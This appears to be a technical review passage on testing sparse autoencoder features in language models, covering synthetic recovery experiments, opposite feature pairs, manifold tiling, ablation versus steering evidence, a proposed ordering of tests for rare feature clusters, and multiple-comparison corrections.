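
### Data with known features

Null data test whether a dictionary contains structure that the data lack, while synthetic data with known directions test whether it recovers real structure. Korznikov and colleagues tested four sparse autoencoder designs on synthetic data with 3,200 true directions. Three designs recovered 7–9% of the directions while explaining 71% of the variance, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found almost only the most frequent features.

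The true frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, so about 1,100 of the true features (35%) were rare by Nanda's cutoff of 1 in 10,000. If dictionaries recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the 43% that TopK recovered would extend down to features that fire about 1 time in 1,100, and the other designs would stop at about 1 in 40. The dictionaries therefore found hardly any of the rare true features, and on data like these, a rare dictionary feature probably doesn't match a rare true one.

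Recovery depended on the type of autoencoder as well as on rarity. When every true feature fired equally often, on 0.6% of tokens, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) found even less recovery with ordinary ReLU dictionaries. The data had 256 true directions in 64 dimensions, with an average of up to eight active at once. In some settings, certain features could fire only when a more common partner did, which reduced their frequency to 1 in 1,024. The experiment tested whether a dictionary would recover such pairs or merge them into one direction.

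It did neither in any of 200 training runs. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the dictionaries used 10 to 28 times as large a share of their features on each input as the true description did. The median cosine between a true direction and its best match, averaged over runs, was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. Random vectors would give about 0.35, so the dictionaries had learned something about the directions. However, Plascencia required 0.95 for a match. Full recovery was a strict test because it meant matching all 256 directions, but even the best setting matched only 3.6% of them on average. Another 3,300 runs with a more common optimizer also produced no full recovery and no merging. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

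These results may not carry over to real activations, which may be easier to decompose. One rough way to compare them is by how much other active features interfere with a reading along a true feature's direction. If k features of equal strength are active in d dimensions and their directions are random, this interference is about √(k/d) times the strength of one feature. That gives 0.45 for Korznikov and colleagues' data and 0.35 for Plascencia's. It would be 0.26 for 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and 0.09 for the 32 that Heap and colleagues used in the 4,096 dimensions of their largest Pythia model. But researchers chose the 160 and the 32, and nobody knows how many features are really active in these models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that recovery should be harder in real data, because real features co-occur while the features in their data were independent. Plascencia's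 dictionaries also lacked resets and auxiliary losses, so that result may not apply to newer designs.

These experiments don't test how rare clusters form, either. In both data sets, the mean is less than a fifth as long as the vector of standard deviations, and there are no quiet neurons with a steady offset.

A Gaussian copy with a planted feature would answer part of the objection. The researcher would add a known direction to perhaps one token in 10,000 and check whether any dictionary feature matches it. The data would have a realistic mean and covariance, and the researcher would know which feature the dictionary should learn. If the dictionary failed to learn the planted feature but still formed a cluster along −S⁻¹m, a similar cluster in the real layer would be poor evidence of a model feature.

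### When should a dictionary recover the true directions?

Theory only partly answers this question. As Levine explains, classical results show that sparse data determine their dictionary up to the order and scale of its entries, if the sets of active entries are exactly sparse and varied enough. Features in a language model violate these conditions because they tend to occur together.

Levine's open problem assumes activations of the form y = Φx + ξ, where the columns of Φ are the true unit directions, x is a sparse list of their strengths with correlated active sets, and ξ is noise. The dictionary minimises the standard penalised loss. The problem is to determine when every minimiser recovers the true directions and when it merges directions that occur together. The answer should depend on the sparsity, the sample size, the correlations between active sets, and the coherence, which is the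 largest absolute cosine between two true directions.

A cluster of genuine features that share a direction has coherence close to 1, so these features are the hardest to tell apart. If they are also rare, even a large sample contains few examples of each. With a solution, researchers would know whether a perfectly trained dictionary could separate such features at all.

A recovery theorem about the best possible dictionary wouldn't settle what training actually produces. That would take a second result, showing that training gets close to that dictionary. For two features, one of which occurs only with the other, a proof shows that the ideal dictionary merges them. Plascencia's trained dictionaries, which had many such pairs to learn, never merged them. This doesn't contradict the proof, because they used a one-layer encoder instead of the ideal sparse code and had far more than two features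 to learn.

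## What does a real shared direction look like?

Most of the tests so far are better at ruling out a real shared direction than at confirming one. No rare cluster appears to correspond to a confirmed model feature, so the best positive examples are features that fire often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues studied dictionary features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these features were training failures, and some had added penalties to the loss to remove them.

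### Opposite pairs

Frequent features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors and nearly opposite decoder vectors. For each feature, Sun and colleagues multiplied its encoder cosine with every other feature by its decoder cosine with that same feature, and kept the largest product. They found that high scores came only from opposite pairs, though two near-identical features could also score near 1. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. If the decoder vectors in Nanda's rare cluster are random, its features would score below 0.1, because only their encoder vectors are similar.

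An opposite pair uses two dictionary features to cover one line through the activation space. The researchers sorted many of these lines by what they track, mostly in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B:

| Kind of feature | What it tracks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation above 0.4 with that distance |
| Context-binding | which of two current topics the text is on | steering moves the continuation to that topic |
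| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the output | removing some of them changes how certain the predictions are |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | part of speech predicts when it fires |
| Principal-component | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

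The context-binding features matter for judging directions that nobody can interpret. In one text, a pair of these features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model towards each member of such pairs and asked a second language model which member's examples the continuation resembled. The second model was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. Someone who looked only at the top-scoring texts across a whole dataset would find no pattern in such a direction and might wrongly dismiss it. Nanda likewise found no pattern in the rare cluster's direction.

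The paper's title overstates its evidence. The paper's categories cover less than half of the frequent features. The principal-component features follow a simple statistic of the activations, and another group has decoder vectors aligned with the common vector b, so those features may only help reconstruct the mean.

### Removing the subspace and retraining

Sun and colleagues also tested whether frequent features depend on something in the activations. They trained a TopK dictionary on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its frequent features from every activation, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of less frequent features. The new dictionary learned virtually no frequent features, while the control dictionary still learned many. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384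 and 32,768 features.

When Nanda kept the weights orthogonal to the rare cluster's direction, a new cluster formed along another direction. For the encoder, this constraint is equivalent to removing the direction from the activations, because an encoder vector orthogonal to a direction gives the same output whether or not the activations contain it. The results suggest that rare features can align along any available direction, unlike frequent features, which need a particular subspace.

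But Nanda blocked a single direction, and the other team removed a whole subspace. If the rare cluster depended on ten directions, blocking one would leave nine. A fairer test would block the first direction, find the new cluster's direction, block that too, and continue. If clusters stopped forming after a few rounds, they would depend on a small part of the activation space, but if they kept forming, the training procedure would be the more likely cause.

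Passing the removal test rules out training as the sole cause, but it doesn't show that the model uses the subspace. Removing the mean's direction from the activations would also eliminate features that reconstruct a large mean, and removing quiet neurons would eliminate a cluster that depends on them. Some of the frequent features are convincing as model features only because of the further evidence about position, letters or topics.

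Frequent features are also an imperfect guide to rare ones. In a million tokens, a frequent feature fires at least 100,000 times, while a feature that fires once in 32,000 tokens fires only about 31 times, so the loss constrains the frequent feature's vectors much more tightly. Nanda's 9,800 scattered decoder vectors probably span the entire activation space, so removing their span would leave nothing to train on. A removal test on that cluster would have to remove the shared encoder direction.

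### Why the loss produces pairs

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives the opposite pairs from the penalised loss. The analysis concerns an ideal dictionary whose feature strengths can be set freely for each activation, without a one-layer encoder.

Suppose the activations vary along a single line. If reconstruction is nearly perfect, the penalty for each activation is proportional to its distance from b, so the best b is the median, which minimizes the average distance to the data. If the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, the median is that minimum. All other values then lie on one side of b, and one feature can represent them. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of b, and the dictionary needs two opposite features because feature strengths can't be negative.

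For example, suppose a variable is 0 on 20% of tokens, 1 on 60% and 2 on 20%. If b is 0, one feature can represent the variable, with an average strength of 1. If b is 1, two opposite features are needed, each firing on 20% of tokens, with a combined average strength of 0.4. This also explains why neither member of a pair fires on more than half of the tokens. According to Dorrell, the pairs disappear in dictionaries that allow negative strengths.

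The loss therefore forces the pattern only when the activations contain a variable that is away from its minimum most of the time. So the pair is partly an artifact of the loss, but it also reflects a real variable in the activations.

The split into two features is an artifact of requiring feature strengths to be non-negative, so the model may not represent two separate things. The line they share is evidence of a real variable in the activations, though that variable may just be the direction in which the activations vary most.

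The same theory is evidence against a large cluster of rare features being real structure. A variable that is usually at its minimum needs one feature, and no variable on a single line needs more than two, so using thousands of features to detect one direction is far from optimal.

Dorrell also proves that if one feature fires only when another does, an optimal dictionary must give both the same decoder vector. Suppose "labrador" fires only together with "dog", both with strength 1 and with decoder vectors at right angles. Their combined penalty is 2. If training turned the labrador feature's decoder vector towards the sum of the two, that feature could produce the same output alone with a penalty of 1.41, and "dog" would not have to fire on labradors.

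Nanda suggested that his rare features differ mainly in their thresholds. If so, they break this rule, because their decoder vectors are scattered, which would fit the view that these features are dying or unfinished. Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs in a GPT-2 dictionary, but tested only the 3,700 features that were active enough. A natural extension would be to count nested pairs inside a rare cluster.

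### One model feature spread over many directions

Some model features need more than a line. In the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for the months form a ring, as do those for the days of the week. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that an ordinary dictionary may have to split such a feature into many pieces. Suppose the feature occupies D dimensions, its activations have length t, and the dictionary can use at most k features at a time to represent it. If k is smaller than D, keeping every error below ε takes at least

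C · (t/ε)^((D − k)/k)

dictionary features, where C doesn't depend on ε. If k is at least D, then D directions are enough.

A ring has D = 2. If only one non-negative dictionary feature is active at a time, it takes 32 evenly spaced features to keep the error below 10% of the radius and 315 to keep it below 1%. With 32 features, neighbours are about 11 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A single model feature can therefore produce dozens of dictionary features that look like near-duplicates.

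This pattern differs from Nanda's cluster in two measurable ways. The decoder vectors around a full ring point in every direction within a plane, so the eigenvalue test gives two equally large outliers, each about 1,024 in a layer of 2,048 neurons. A single outlier would dominate only if the feature covered a narrow arc. Each dictionary feature on a ring also fires on its own arc, whereas 95% of Nanda's rare features fired together on one input.

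The sparsity penalty encourages splitting even when a few directions would be enough. For a point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions, the penalty is 1.41 if both features represent it and 1 if a third feature points at it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such a direction always lowers the penalised loss in their idealised setting, where the penalty is not too large. The proof doesn't cover TopK, but they saw splitting with TopK too. On synthetic features with 16 dimensions, reducing the number of active dictionary features from 64 to 32 raised the number that did most of the reconstruction from about 32 to 647. For features with four dimensions, that number stayed near eight.

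Eight features, or 32 for the larger features, is two per dimension, which is what opposite pairs along each axis would give. Eric Michaud and colleagues found the same ratio in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. When they trained dictionaries on points on a circle, dozens of features covered the circle, each firing on its own arc. When the points also varied in length between 0.5 and 2, extra features stopped helping at about two per dimension.

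The one-layer encoder probably explains the difference. At length 1, a threshold of 0.98 lets a feature fire only within about 11 degrees of its encoder vector. At length 2, the same threshold lets it fire within 61 degrees, and at length 0.5 it never fires. So a fixed threshold can't select a narrow arc when the length varies. Michaud and colleagues consider varying lengths more realistic, which makes extensive tiling less likely in real models, though they leave the question open.

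Researchers found near-duplicate decoder vectors, with cosines above 0.97, in some Gemma Scope dictionaries and judged them to be training artifacts. Tiling could also have produced them, since neighbouring features are this similar when 26 or more are evenly spaced around a circle. But in a real tiling both neighbours would fire, on adjacent parts of the circle, and the nearest neighbours the researchers checked were all dead.

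Many of the surviving partners responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wondered whether the dictionary had begun to tile a real structure before one member of each close pair died during training. If so, the duplicates would be artifacts caused by real structure, and anyone who dismissed them would miss that structure.

### Features that follow the length of the activation

Naihin and Stambler studied features that track an activation's length, a real quantity that the model may not use. Many language models apply RMSNorm before each computation, which divides the activation by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Doubling an activation therefore doubles every encoder reading but leaves the next computation's input unchanged. Naihin and Stambler found that swapping the directions of random pairs of activations changed the model's predictions 219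 times as much as swapping their lengths.

One study compared an ordinary dictionary for the language model Qwen3-8B with one whose encoder could learn how much to rely on activation length. Only 8,661 of the ordinary dictionary's 64,450 live features had a counterpart in the other dictionary with similar firing and a similar decoder vector. Of the remaining features' firings, 86% occurred on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. The second encoder could have learned to rely fully on length, but after training it responded mostly to direction. At the same reconstruction quality, the second dictionary's best single features identified labelled concepts with 81% accuracy, compared with 67% for the ordinary dictionary.

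If the longest activations point in similar directions, as massive activations tend to, features that respond to length could share a direction too. A researcher can test a cluster for this by shrinking the activations that make its features fire to a typical length. If the features stop firing, they depended on length as well as direction.

However, dependence on length doesn't prove that a direction is useless. On the sentiment task, the ordinary dictionary did better than the new one, and the new encoder lost its advantage in the deep layers of models with LayerNorm, an older form of normalization. The nullspace features are a more direct counterexample. They lie largely in directions that the model's final matrix maps to nearly zero, so they barely affect any particular word. But they add length, which makes the final normalization shrink everything else and leaves the model less certain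 of its next token.

Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the direction of one such pair. The model's predictions became more certain, as expected if the other components were shrunk less. The effect was much smaller when they held the normalization factor fixed. The model therefore appears to use the length of the component along this direction to scale the other components, even though the direction has little to do with any particular word.

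### Features in the right place that never fire

A dictionary feature can also match a model feature's direction without ever detecting that feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Mohamed Abdessalem Bal measured how often this happens in a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK dictionaries of 128 features on the network's activations, a good one with four active features per input and a deliberately poor one with 13.

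Bal matched each of the 22 known features to the decoder vector with the largest absolute cosine similarity. In the removal test, Bal presented one known feature alone, set the matched dictionary feature to zero, and measured how much the network's output for the known feature fell. In the steering test, Bal forced the dictionary feature on when the known feature was absent.

In the poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched features never fired on 500 inputs that contained the known feature, so removing them changed nothing. Only one of the 17 met the usual standard for recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes the 17 as 77% of the features that met it. In a more tightly controlled re-run, 18 of the 22 met the standard, and three of those never fired. In the good dictionary, two of the 22 were inert in both runs, with cosines above 0.999.

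The near-perfect matches failed because the toy network stored some features as exact opposites. A dictionary feature for one member of such a pair also has an absolute cosine near 1 with the other member, but it can't fire in response to that member because ReLU sets negative readings to zero. This accounts for every inert match in the re-run. Bal ignored the sign when matching, so another dictionary feature with the opposite sign may have fired correctly. The audit therefore shows that absolute cosine can select the wrong dictionary feature, but not that the dictionary lacked a feature for the other member.

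Steering worked on these inert matches. When Bal forced them to a negative strength, the output for the known feature rose 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. The encoder cannot produce a negative strength, so this shows that the network responds to the direction, but not that the dictionary feature detects anything.

Bal then tested a published GPT-2 dictionary on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from example sentences. At a lower threshold, a cosine of 0.5, seven concepts had a match, and one of the matched features never fired on its concept. One decoder vector was the closest to the estimated directions of eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. That vector could be a feature with many uses, or the estimated directions could share a component unrelated to the concepts.

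### Why removing is better evidence than adding

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes removal as evidence that a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in some context. Removal is the better test of whether a model uses a direction, because it takes away something the model produced. Steering adds a direction, which can create a state the model never reaches, and almost any large enough change will affect the output.

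Steering a language model along even a random direction can have an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points, and by 7.8 at twice the strength. The direction under study had an effect of 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. Without that control, some of the effect of the added vector's size would have looked like an effect of its direction.

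A random control may also be too easy to beat. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a direction for one task with equally long directions for other tasks. In a Llama model, the task's own direction had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, and the others had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the task's own direction had an effect of 0.54, a random one 0.18, and three directions for other tasks 0.61 to 0.67. With only the random control, the effect in Qwen would have looked specific to the task.

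*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how copying a direction's value from one real input to another can also mislead, even though it seems safer than adding an arbitrary amount. Suppose a state has two coordinates, where the first varies between inputs but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but is always 0. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (−1, 0). If we copy the value along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 from the second input to the first, the state becomes (0, −1). The second coordinate now has a value that neither input produced, and the output changes even though the model never used the diagonal. Many such mixed directions are possible in Nanda's layer, because three quarters of its dimensions can't affect the output.

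The size of an effect is also a poor guide if someone chose the direction for its effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied directions that researchers train to change a model's answer when they copy the value from another input. On movie reviews, one learned direction moved a small Qwen model's answer three times as far as copying the entire final state. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Changing only the training objective removed most of the excess. Dictionary training doesn't reward such effects, but a researcher who tries thousands of features and reports the strongest one selects for them in much the same way.

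Removal has the opposite weakness. It can show no effect even when a feature matters, because other dictionary features may carry the same information or the model may recover it from another token. *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering for this reason. With a cluster, it makes sense to remove all the features together and to treat a missing effect as weaker evidence than a clear one.

Dalili and Mahdavi's result on months in Mistral-7B is convincing because their removal and addition experiments agree, and both have controls. They trained a dictionary whose features are small subspaces instead of single directions, and removed the one that best detected months. On prompts that called for a month, the probability that the model gave to month names fell from 86% to 41%. Removing comparison subspaces left it at 85% or more. On other prompts, adding a vector from the month subspace raised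 the probability from 6% to 79%, while comparison vectors never raised it above 8.3%.

### How many firings a test needs

Averaging over all tokens, as Nanda's removal test did, hides the effect of a rare feature. If removing a feature that fires once in 32,000 tokens raises the model's loss by 0.1 wherever it fires, the average loss rises by only about 0.000003.

It is much better to compare the loss with and without the feature only on the tokens where it fires. In Nanda's one-layer model, this captures the feature's whole effect on the loss, because changing a neuron's activation at one token affects only the prediction made at that token. If the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 between tokens, an average change of 0.1 is three standard errors from zero after 225 firings. Collecting 225 firings takes about 7 million tokens for this feature and 225 million for one that fires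 once in a million. Detecting an average change of 0.01 equally reliably would take a hundred times as many tokens.

Testing each of Nanda's 9,800 rare features separately at a threshold of three standard errors would make about 13 removals look harmful by chance. Testing the whole cluster at once avoids this but doesn't necessarily supply more data. If most of the features fire on the same few tokens, thousands of them provide hardly more independent observations than one.

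## In what order should a newly found cluster be tested?

Tests for a cluster of rare features take anywhere from a few seconds of computing to many training runs, and a quick test can make a longer one unnecessary. No published protocol seems to combine these tests, so the order below is a proposal.

| Test | Quantity | Rough cost | Origin it can exclude | Wrong conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
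| 1. Encoder and decoder spectra | largest eigenvalue of each, against the noise edge | two matrix decompositions | chance | "It isn't chance, so the model represents it" |
| 2. Known directions | cosine with the mean, with b and with the least-firing direction | one pass over activations, one matrix solve | these simple statistics, if all the cosines are low | "It's unrelated to the mean, so no constant input causes it" |
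| 3. Few tokens | share of the firings and of the variance due to the ten largest tokens | one pass over activations | a handful of unusual tokens | "Many tokens carry it, so it has a meaning" |
| 4. Centred data | size and direction of any new cluster | one training run | a large mean | "It survived, so the mean played no part" |
| 5. New seeds | matches of encoder vectors, decoder vectors and subspaces, each against chance | two or more runs | an accident of one run | "It returns, so it's a model feature" |
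| 6. Gaussian copy and untrained network | size, tightness and direction of any cluster | two runs | training combined with the mean and covariance, if no cluster forms | "The copy has no cluster, so the original is real" |
| 7. Removal and retraining | rare features that still align, against a control removal | two runs per round | training as the sole cause | "It's gone, so the model uses it" |
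| 8. Ablation in the network | change in loss where the features fire, against control directions | forward passes | a direction that the model doesn't use | "The average loss barely moved, so it's useless" |

Ablation comes last, even though it often takes less compute than a training run, because the retraining tests can change what a researcher should remove. For example, retraining with new seeds may recover the same subspace but no single direction.

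Each of Nanda's training runs took about 12 hours on one A6000 graphics card. At that rate, the seven runs in the table would take three and a half days.

### Tests that need no training

The spectra should include every rare feature, even those that look broken. Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1, which is a reasonable way to discard collapsed features before comparing seeds. But if the decoder vectors in Nanda's cluster are random, their cosines with the encoder vectors are typically about 0.02, so this filter would discard nearly the whole cluster before anyone examined it.

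The second test depends on b, which changes during training. By the end, b may be so close to the mean that the least-firing direction is mostly sampling error. A copy of the dictionary saved when the cluster formed gives a better comparison.

The third test should use text that resembles the dictionary's training text. Dorrell tested a GPT-2 dictionary on its training text and found no features that fired only when another did, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a feature for French loanwords fired widely on French text, including every time a certain grammatical feature fired. Features that fire together on unfamiliar text may therefore be largely unrelated on ordinary text.

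### Tests that need training

Centring isn't enough for every layer. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank of the activations' covariance is below about 2% of the layer's dimensions, which you can check with a single batch of activations. Centring changed little in GPT-2 and Pythia, where the mean is small, so clusters in those models can be expected to survive it. Holding b fixed at the mean would keep the offset from returning.

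Runs with new seeds have to be long, because a short run can make a reproducible feature look like an accident. Anyone who has to train on fewer activations should sample them at random. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were as far apart as possible, training shifted towards long activation vectors, and that shift alone could produce features that follow length. They also point out that a feature can have the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings even when both cosines are only moderate, so the cosines should be reported along with the partners.

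A second training recipe can be more informative than another seed, because the number of features that fail to reappear depends heavily on the dictionary's design. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that in GPT-2 experiments, 9.8% of the features in TopK dictionaries with 64 active features almost never reappeared in training runs with other seeds. The figure was 0.3% for ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty and about 62 active features, although these explained less of the variance (83% against 89%).

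### Comparing ablations across seeds

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) combined the seed test with ablation in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one feature's contribution from a layer and measured the change in the model's output, then did the same with the feature's best match from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when the second dictionary's decoder vectors were frozen at random values.

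A cheaper version compares the two contributions at the edited layer, without running the rest of the network. The squared difference, divided by the squared size of the first contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of the sizes of those activations. For a given c, the smallest possible error is 1 − c², which occurs when ρ = 1 and r = c. At a decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold for calling two features the same, the error is at least 0.51. This is above Li's limit of 0.25, so two features can meet the usual threshold and still add clearly different vectors.

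Rare features need more data than this experiment used. Li included only features active on at least 8 of 500 images in each of two sets. In DINOv2, 500 images give 128,500 tokens, so a feature that fires once in 32,000 tokens would fire about four times.

Before running any ablation on a layer like Nanda's, researchers should calculate what share of the direction's squared length lies in the 1,536 dimensions that can't affect the model's output. For a random direction, the share is about 75%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points.

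### Nanda's cluster

The encoder spectrum rules out chance, but the largest decoder eigenvalue has not been tested. Nanda found no link between the shared direction and the mean. That direction's cosines with b and with the least-firing direction have not been tested, although Anthropic's explanation depends on b.

No one has tested whether a few inputs like the one that fired 95% of the rare features account for most of the firings. Centred retraining has not been tested on this model either.

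The second seed gave nearly the same average encoder vector, but the decoder vectors were not compared across seeds. If they are random, the error at the edited layer is at least 0.99 even for a feature's best match, so we would learn almost nothing about the effect of removing a feature by removing its match.

The Gaussian copy and the untrained network have not been tested. Blocking the direction led to a new cluster, but Nanda ran no control and no second round. Removing the features barely changed the average score, though their effect on the tokens where they fire has not been tested.

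Nanda ran the seed test before anyone had compared the direction with b or the quiet neurons. That comparison takes seconds and might have suggested Anthropic's explanation sooner.

### An opposite pair in Gemma 2

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes a pair of features at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B whose combined activation closely follows the model's uncertainty about the next token. The eigenvalue test helps little with only two vectors, but the two features' encoder vectors are nearly opposite, and so are their decoder vectors, which rules out chance. Some frequent features line up with b, but whether this pair does has not been tested. Both features fire on more than a tenth of all text, so a handful of tokens can't explain them.

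The effects of centring the data and changing the seed have not been tested, although similar pairs appear in GPT-2 and in dictionaries of two designs. The number of frequent features also levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, whereas the ultralow density cluster shrank with longer training.

The Gaussian copy and the untrained network have not been tested. Dorrell's theory suggests that a Gaussian copy would also produce opposite pairs, because a Gaussian variable is almost never at its minimum. If so, the pairing alone is weak evidence of what the model computes.

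Interventions give this case the strongest evidence of the three that the model uses the direction. Frequent features passed Sun and colleagues' removal test, though that test covered the whole group, in a different dictionary for the same layer. Ablating the pair itself changed how certain the model's predictions were.

### The unstable features of GPT-2

Most of these features probably aren't rare by Nanda's cutoff. The effective rank of their decoder vectors is known, but neither the largest decoder eigenvalue nor any of the encoder spectrum has been tested. The features also haven't been compared with the mean, b or the least-firing direction.

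Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many different vocabulary items make each feature fire, and found that unstable features often respond to punctuation or word fragments. A single item, such as a comma, can occur thousands of times, so this doesn't test whether a few individual occurrences dominate.

A large mean is an unlikely cause, because the researchers normalised the activations by their mean and standard deviation before training. Only the region occupied by the decoder vectors recurred reliably across seeds. Unstable features also formed in an untrained GPT-2, but the researchers did not test whether those features shared a region. They also did not test encoder matches, a Gaussian copy, or removal and retraining. Masking the features changed the average loss only modestly, but the effect where the features fire was not tested.

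In one further experiment, giving more weight to reconstruction errors in low-variance directions reduced the share of unstable features but also greatly reduced the variance explained. This suggests that ordinary squared error may constrain those directions too weakly for different runs to produce the same features.

### Choosing a cluster biases the test

If a researcher picks a group of features because they look aligned, testing the same vectors for alignment proves very little. Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, chooses any direction, and keeps the 1,000 vectors with the highest cosines to it. Their average squared cosine with that direction is 3.2 times the chance value. The group's largest eigenvalue is about 6.2, above the noise edge of 5.9 for 1,000 vectors, so the group passes the test even though the vectors are random.

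Nanda's result doesn't have this problem, because he grouped the features by firing frequency before looking at their directions. Someone who has already chosen a group by its alignment can take the direction from a dictionary trained with one seed and test it on a second dictionary trained with another. The features in the second dictionary must be chosen without using alignment, for example by taking every feature that fires below a certain frequency.

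Autoencoders trained from two seeds on the same activations can still share the quirks of one text sample, so the data need splitting too. Text is best split by whole documents, since neighbouring tokens are related. Li used 4,000 images for training, 500 for making predictions and 500 for scoring them, then repeated the scoring on 500 fresh images. Li also fixed the pass limit in advance and marked every analysis added later. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies neural networks that solve physics equations, also stored a timestamped record of the code containing its predictions and thresholds before training any of the networks held back for testing.

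### Correcting for many clusters

A large dictionary may contain many candidate clusters, and some will pass a test by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* raises the same problem for individual features that seem to correlate with a label.

Suppose a researcher ablates 20 candidate clusters on fresh text and gets these six smallest p-values, with the other 14 all above 0.1:

0.0004, 0.003, 0.012, 0.019, 0.031, 0.045

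All six p-values are below 0.05, but even if none of the 20 clusters had any effect, one p-value would fall below 0.05 on average. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.0025, and only the first cluster's p-value is below that.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%, it compares the k-th smallest p-value with a limit of k × 0.1/20 and accepts every p-value up to the largest one within its limit. The fourth value, 0.019, is below its limit of 0.020. The fifth and sixth exceed their limits of 0.025 and 0.030, so four clusters pass.

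This guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. Neither condition is certain to hold for clusters in one dictionary, because when one cluster accounts for part of an activation, it leaves less for the others to account for. A version that works under any dependence between the tests divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, and again only the first cluster passes. The count of 20 must include any clusters that the researcher examined and then dropped.

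The number of control directions limits how small a p-value can be. Sun and colleagues compared their ablations with those of 50 random features. Ranking one effect among 50 controls can't give a p-value below 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching the Bonferroni limit of 0.0025 for 20 clusters would take at least 399 controls.
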